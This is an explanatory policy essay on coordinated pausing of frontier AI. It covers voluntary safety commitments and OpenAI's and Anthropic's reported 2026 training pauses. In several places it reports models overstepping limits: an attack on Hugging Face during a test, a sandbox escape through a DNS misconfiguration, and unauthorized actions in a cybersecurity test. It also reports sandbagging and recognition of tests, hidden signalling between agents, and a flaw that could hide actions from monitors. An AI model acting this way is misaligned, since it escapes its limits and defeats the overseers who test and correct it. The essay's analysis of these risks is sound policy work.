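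An independent arbitrator would settle any dispute over whether Cedar's model is similar to Ash's. The three companies would decide together when to resume. If they did so by majority vote, Birch and Cedar could end the pause while Ash was still trying to find out what went wrong.

A shared auditor tests all three developers' models against the same threshold. It reports the failure directly to Birch and Cedar, so Ash can't delay the news. It could also run the break-in test on Cedar's model, which would be fairer than making Cedar pause because of a resemblance. But the auditor can't switch off Cedar's computers. If Cedar refuses to pause, the remedy is still a claim for breach of contract, and Cedar may again decide to pay.

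If pausing were a legal duty, Ash would have to pause and report the failure to a regulator, which would alert Birch and Cedar. Alaga and Schuett write that the regulator would be "asking" other developers to suspend similar work, but in their comparison of the versions, the regulator enforces that step too. A statute would have to make clear that Birch and Cedar must comply. If Cedar refused, it would then face an investigation and fines it couldn't negotiate away, unless it operated from a country without such a law.

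Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually have a legal duty to pause, but they see the shared auditor as the best compromise between what is desirable and what is achievable. They doubt that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement. It is also doubtful that developers would agree to a shared auditor, because each would give up its own decision about when to stop. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organization that could do the job, ARC Evals, now METR. An auditor might also be safer under competition law, since Felstead says a direct agreement between rivals carries more legal risk.

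### False alarms and weak tests

"Coordinated Pausing" acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the scheme's benefits. The main benefit would be time to study a real model that has a dangerous ability. The paper also raises the concern that people could stop listening after repeated warnings.

One failed test pauses several developers, so false alarms add up quickly. Suppose three developers each test four harmless models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a model. The chance of at least one needless joint pause in a year is 46%. If the other developers pause only after a second, independent test confirms the failure, the chance falls to about 3%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring two failures catches only 81%. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer whose model failed to pause after the first failure, and the others after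 the second.

Some false alarms might be deliberate. A leading developer could falsely declare a failure in order to hold back its rivals, and a developer that is behind could do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers. These would make such deception risky because several teams would probably have to take part.

The opposite temptation, to avoid failing, is probably stronger. Alaga and Schuett hope that developers will invest in safety so that their models pass, but making the test easier costs less. Suppose a model breaks into the test network in one attempt out of ten. It has a 90% chance of looking harmless if the tester tries once, but a 12% chance if the tester tries twenty times. A developer could therefore avoid a pause by making fewer attempts, without falsifying anything. It could also train the model to pass a particular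 test without removing the danger.

A joint pause gives a developer less to lose by being honest when its model fails. If Ash had to stop alone, it would lose ground to Birch and Cedar, but it loses much less if they stop too. However, all three now benefit from tests that nobody fails. In the shared-auditor version, the auditor writes the tests with input from the developers, who might all push for lenient ones. The pressure would be greater if each developer chose its own auditor, a variation that Alaga and Schuett allow.

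Alaga and Schuett suggest making tests harder to game by keeping the questions and parts of the method secret and by running long evaluations that involve people. The auditor also needs to know that the model it tested is the one being released. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 showed that the released version differed from the one outsiders had audited. A cloud provider could compare digital fingerprints of the audited and released models' weights, but every later update would change the fingerprint and might require another test.

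### Telling others about a failure

Birch and Cedar can't judge whether their models are similar to Ash's unless they know something about how Ash built its model, and those details could help someone else build a model with the same ability. A shared auditor could tell Birch and Cedar only which of their models must stop. The voluntary version doesn't restrict information this way because it relies on public pressure, which depends on published results.

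Developers may also keep bad news to themselves. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, independent researchers found more incidents that they say OpenAI knew about but did not disclose. Developers have similar reasons to hide failed tests. This counts against the pausing agreement, because it relies on each developer to report its own failures to the other parties.

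A legal duty wouldn't guarantee openness either. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but is not publishing it. If a pausing law relied on unpublished criteria like these, outsiders couldn't tell whether the regulator had let a dangerous model through.

Testing can also do harm. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The Hugging Face attack supports their concern. It began during an internal OpenAI evaluation of cyberattack ability, using models that OpenAI had made less likely to refuse, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. In the 2023 scheme,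 developers isolate a model once they discover a dangerous ability, but for tests like this one they would need to isolate it before the test starts.

### Models that recognize a test

A pause trigger depends on a reliable test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell the difference. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

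These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, since the researchers asked the models directly. They also measure only recognition, and evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

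For a test like Ash's, the main worry is sandbagging, when a model performs below its true ability. Early demonstrations relied on heavy prompting. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes examples in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers, or told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. These results are weak evidence that models would hide an ability unprompted. But auditors might not notice if one did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that testers couldn't reliably tell models trained to underperform from harmless ones. A model that recognizes a test can also use its knowledge of the test to cheat, which raises its score and can cause a false alarm.

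The 2023 scheme doesn't provide for tests that give no usable answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognize the test. If an inconclusive test counts as a pass, a model can avoid a pause by recognizing the test. If it counts as a failure, joint pauses could become routine as models get better at recognizing tests. An agreement could instead hold back only that model until auditors find a better test, and let the other developers continue.

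The problem may be worse at the end of a pause. Before resuming work on a model, its developer has to show that it behaves well after further training. That training may also teach the model what tests look like, so it could pass the stricter safety threshold without being any safer in real use. Tests that closely resemble real use would help, as would monitoring after work resumes.

### What later proposals kept

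Anthropic's 2026 essay on AI systems building their successors returned to the questions that Alaga and Schuett had tried to answer. In the passage that Felstead quotes, Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." It adds that developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The essay does not set those conditions, whereas the 2023 scheme at least names a failed test as the trigger.

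Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal is closest to the shared auditor. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he wants an industry-wide body to test frontier models before release, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Developers would still share a tester, but one failed test would not automatically require all of them to pause. Testing before release would also come too late to stop a dangerous training run.

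Elon Musk wants competitors to examine one another's models before release. Alaga and Schuett had already considered this option, but cited a survey of 51 experts in which scrutiny between laboratories was among the least popular measures, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Competitors have the expertise to find flaws in each other's models but also a commercial interest in the results.

Under Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, which Altman has said OpenAI will also adopt, the evaluators would report incidents and track safety practices. But a finding at one company wouldn't by itself require another to stop.

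## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

In 2023 and 2024, developers made two joint pledges, one to the White House and one at an AI summit in Seoul. Both were much looser than the pausing scheme. Researchers have since checked what the companies did, so the pledges provide some evidence of how well competing companies keep voluntary promises.

### Eight promises to the White House

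On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's administration. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text of the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways for users to recognize AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, research the risks to society, and build AI systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. None of the eight requires a company to pause or limits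 how capable a model may be.

Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the scope changed. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, so it might never apply to a developer that stayed just behind the leader. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

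### A limit that each company draws for itself

At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul pledge, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

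On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below them.

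This promise comes much closer to a pause than anything in the White House pledge, but it leaves most of the decisions to the company. The company chooses the thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate". It also decides how far to involve outside testers and whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it can change its approach if it publicly explains why. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and its tests give mixed results. The company can conclude that its filters make the model safe enough and release it without breaking the promise.

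Other parts of the text are firmer. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest thresholds. The text also makes no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead with something dangerous. But if one signer's model crosses a threshold, the other signers don't have to do anything, so the companies made separate promises rather than agreeing to pause together.

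Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025, to show how it was meeting the commitments. The framework sets out the company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. The researchers then looked for evidence that each of the sixteen signers met each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest until they agreed.

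The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, came last with 13%. The differences between commitments were just as large:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities and limits | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
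| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing systems by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

There are two figures for model weights because the paper gives Palantir 0% in the introduction and 100% in the table of results. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring area on either figure.

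Companies scored highest on labeling, but this result is inflated because the half that don't make audio or image models all got full marks, in many cases because they had nothing to label. Labeling accounts for 4 of the 30 indicators, so a company that produces only text could gain 13 percentage points for promises that didn't apply to it. The eight companies that do make audio or image models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

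The low scores are also hard to interpret because, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. A developer with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, and in this study it would get the same score as a developer with no security. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The scoring could also be too generous, because companies received credit for helpful steps even if they took others that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although the study notes that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

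Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show they were kept and require companies to report on their progress. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, though the page is the company's own account.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the original sixteen signers had published a framework by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had only a draft. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published a framework.

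xAI went on to miss its own deadline for a final version, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. It finished the document that August, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By December, twelve of the twenty signers had a framework, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports. Nvidia, a later signer, was among them. None of the three Chinese signers had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but neither had five companies from other countries.

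Some companies published frameworks that did not fully include the most important Seoul promise, "not to develop or deploy". In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight include conditions for halting its development. Only six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, include both. By this measure, fewer than a third of the twenty signers had written the full promise into their own rules.

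The wording was often loose as well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young field, but a company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the frameworks could have been much stronger. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it impossible for an outsider to show that a company has broken the commitment.

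### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, without publishing a report on its safety testing. Google still had not published one on April 9, when Fortune (2025) wrote that the White House commitment to publish such reports almost certainly covered the model.

On August 29, 2025, a cross-party group of 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its international safety pledges, in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI shared with TIME. They asked the company to clarify its commitments on releasing models and working with government testers, and to say when it would publish safety evaluations, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir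 Demis Hassabis* (2025) that a dangerous race could follow if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its model.

Google eventually published a report, and it can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments. They don't say how soon after a release a company must report, and they let companies withhold sensitive commercial information. The complaint that Google went against the purpose of the commitments is stronger, because people were already using the model before anyone outside the company could read how Google had tested it.

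### Whether the pledges changed anything

The timing of the safety frameworks is the best evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did. Companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the pledge's deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). European rules were also approaching, so companies might have published some of these frameworks anyway. The pledge can't explain the earliest frameworks, since METR dates the first to September 2023, eight months before the pledge.

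There is less evidence that the White House commitments made a difference, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the US government, by giving its AI Safety Institute access to their models. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

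Information sharing between companies has gone further since that study. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models, attempts to access them without authorization, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which firms or what kinds of incident were involved. Joining such a forum was one of the White House promises, so the pledge may have contributed to this sharing.

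For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline. Mistral got an F for safety frameworks, the same grade as DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai got a D−, the same as Alibaba, which didn't sign either. The comparison is rough because it covers so few companies, but signing didn't guarantee a better grade.

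Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to the grades, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, because Mistral was already publishing weights when it promised to write one.

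The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, a condition that is not in the Seoul text. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competitive pressure erodes such commitments.

Competitive pressure convincingly explains the retreat on pausing, but it is a much weaker explanation for the missing frameworks. Writing a policy document takes few resources, and IBM or Samsung would hardly have fallen behind by doing so. They probably had little reason to write one, because neither pledge includes a penalty. Google's late report drew critical press coverage and a letter from parliamentarians, and the 2026 index still lists Mistral and Z.ai as signers.

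A California law, SB 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Even several such fines would probably cost a leading developer less than a long pause. The fines also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since violations of a vague rule are harder to prove.

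## Promises and pauses by single companies

A company can also make a promise alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written down what they would do if their models became too dangerous or a rival behaved recklessly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work for days or weeks. These pauses are better evidence than any policy document of what a developer will give up while its competitors carry on.

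### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, warns that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but the charter suggests a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

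In the 2013 race model, keeping this promise would mean OpenAI had zero enmity towards that rival, and a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to cut corners on safety. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. Suppose Anthropic thought it had a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, but OpenAI put that chance at 40%. OpenAI could keep competing without breaking its promise. It could also do so if it accepted the 60% estimate but objected to Anthropic's values.

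OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June lists democratization first among the five core principles that the company says guide its work. OpenAI also said in November that it supports a competitive ecosystem rather than a race with a single winner, according to NDTV Profit (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with a plan to put its staff and computers behind one leading project, so a rival would be unwise to count on the clause.

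### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training its own models if they became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to resume only once the safeguards caught up. It made this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each.

Anthropic's pledge already had an exception by October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk and press the American government to act.

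Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

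Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), put rough numbers on this argument. If Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well when it builds very advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

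That is a good argument against stopping permanently, but a much weaker argument against a short delay. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 66.7%. If a delay cuts Anthropic's chance of being first to one in four, the overall chance falls to 65%. The extra safety work would make up for this if it raised the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic is first from 80% to about 87%. The calculation also depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals.

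The "significant lead" condition probably leaves little of the old pledge in force, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Anthropic will seldom have a lead that it considers significant. The remaining promise is more general. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice if this belief were wrong, or why he would then stop. The objection is strong because nobody outside the company can check a change of belief, whereas the 2023 policy at least named levels at which outsiders could ask whether Anthropic had kept its word.

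Amodei calls his broader case for one-sided promises the "Race to the Top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both, although it would still have influence in second place.

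Recruitment may well spread practices that take little effort, such as publishing a safety framework, but it is less likely to spread a pause that delays a company by months. Exceptions that depend on rivals' behavior have spread at least as well as promises to pause, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added one within about six months of Anthropic's.

The law does little to hold Anthropic to the Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi points out that the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53. SB 53's fines would probably apply to that framework, so Anthropic can rewrite the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy with little legal risk.

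### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. These measures would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, so Google's adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower exception, which allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully add to them. It must also announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

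These clauses make some sense for misuse, because blocking a request in ChatGPT protects fewer people if criminals can already get the same attack instructions from a rival's model. The clauses make much less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger to that of the first.

OpenAI's clause also allows it to do less when a rival is careless, without ever obliging it to do more when a rival is careful. Google's wording could apply in both cases, though it doesn't require Google to adopt a measure once its rivals have. A clause that helped in the assurance game would instead commit each developer to pausing if the others did.

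OpenAI would have to know how well a rival protects its models to use its exception properly. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it doesn't know this. If that is true, it can't show that its safeguards are stronger than a rival's or tell whether a rival is matching its restraint.

### OpenAI's pauses

The two companies stopped or delayed work at least six times in 2026.

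| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
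| OpenAI, September | A model in training got onto the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Unreliable behavior in internal tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still cited as held back on November 18 |
| Anthropic, November | A higher internal standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January |

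The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test. OpenAI had run the test without the usual guardrails because it expected the models to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

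OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a second trigger. On August 7, the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave engineers time to strengthen the training environments, test them by attacking them, and extend monitoring to more of the work.

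OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and used them to gather evidence that its safeguards worked. It planned to start the largest run once it had more evidence of alignment, but didn't say how much would be enough. It started that run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

The new monitoring system includes a more precise rule for stopping. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. None of the companies' public promises about pausing clearly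 does this.

Before the September pause, OpenAI had cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and given them a stored copy of the web to practice on. On September 20, a model found another way onto the internet. It exploited an error in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and said it would restart only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

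Some of those models kept working on security during the pause. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it sent teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking skills, to look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to send each other hidden signals through the hardware. They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI made repairs and restarted on October 1.

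The September pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models. OpenAI still keeps the models off the live internet during training. It has also added extensive testing by attacking agents to its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

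OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. A rival that relied on its public statements would have thought the pause lasted at least 33 days, three times its real length. The delay did no obvious harm, but under an agreement in which each developer pauses only while the others do, it would have given OpenAI a 22-day head start.

The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So OpenAI's claim that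 its environments were safe enough to restart rested mainly on its own tests.

The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an already trained model that had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A pause on releases still allows development to continue.

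### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a training pause. According to Nolan (2026), it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's own post of August 31 describes a more limited step. The company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, where models practice tasks, so training in less risky environments could presumably continue.

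The delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is different because no accident came before it. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue.

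Anthropic set a date for the restart but will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The company itself sets the standard for sufficient progress.

Anthropic has used some of the delay to make changes that outsiders could check if the company let them in. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei says this number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

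The company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, even though it had put some general releases and full internal use of one model on hold. It had planned to begin pretraining that month. Because the company was still announcing models, customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

The LessWrong commenter Archimedes asked, below StanislavKrym's post, whether outsiders could distinguish the delay from an ordinary training cycle. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for the next stage, reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. This is somewhat persuasive, since more than 100 people are changing jobs because of the new priorities. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks before the essay, as Lotz notes, so investors could sue over a false statement about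 its plans. These are reasons to believe that Anthropic moved the date, but they don't show how much progress it lost. An auditor could estimate the loss by comparing the company's training schedule from before the decision with its later computing records.

### What rivals did in the meantime

During OpenAI's September pause, its competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the model's escape. On September 30, the day before OpenAI restarted, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, initially with restricted access, as 9to5Google and Business Today reported.

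These launches don't show that Anthropic or Google took advantage of the pause. A company takes months to train a model and prepare its release, so both must have done most of the work before September 20. A better test would be whether either company changed its training plans after learning that OpenAI had stopped, but that information is internal to the companies.

There is also little sign that one company's pause led another to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in the summer, each in response to incidents involving its own models. Google and Meta have also reported models doing things in tests that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Anthropic's November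 delay is the most likely to have been a response to others' restraint, because it followed OpenAI's pauses and the calls for pacing, but the reason Amodei gave was Anthropic's own safety standard.

OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' standards fits this pattern. Each company pauses under rules the others can't see, and restarts when it sees fit. For its part, OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, its proposed basis for capability limits, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. The figures would help rivals estimate how capable its models are, but wouldn't show whether training had stopped or how well OpenAI was guarding the models.

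### How much the pauses cost

Both companies describe the cost as high. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August and says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but gives no figure for either. Its two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. If all progress at OpenAI stopped during that time while a rival three months behind worked at full speed, the pauses would have used up a little over a quarter of OpenAI's lead.

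Progress clearly didn't stop altogether. In mid-August, around the time of the first pause, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026). The count doesn't distinguish small experiments from large ones, and AI agents now make it easy to run many small ones, so it doesn't measure how much research the company lost. But it is strong evidence against treating the pause as two weeks of lost work. An agreement that stopped only the largest runs would let a great deal of research continue.

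Some costs continue after a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A company that spends $1 billion on running such models would pay roughly $200 million more with the monitoring. If rivals monitor their models less closely, this extra cost is a lasting disadvantage, and a common monitoring standard might be worth more to OpenAI than a joint two-week pause.

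The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that no company can risk stopping unless its rivals stop too. Both companies stopped alone, OpenAI twice in about two months. But they also had selfish reasons. A developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits and new regulation, and one whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable property. In the two-company game, these dangers raise the payoff from a short pause even when the rival races. They might not justify a year-long pause, or one over a danger that falls mostly on other people.

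The companies are also the main source of information about these pauses. They chose what to stop, when to tell the public and what counted as fixed. A government can impose a halt that a company cannot lift. In June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department did not define the national security concerns it cited, so a government order isn't necessarily explained more openly than a company's own pause.

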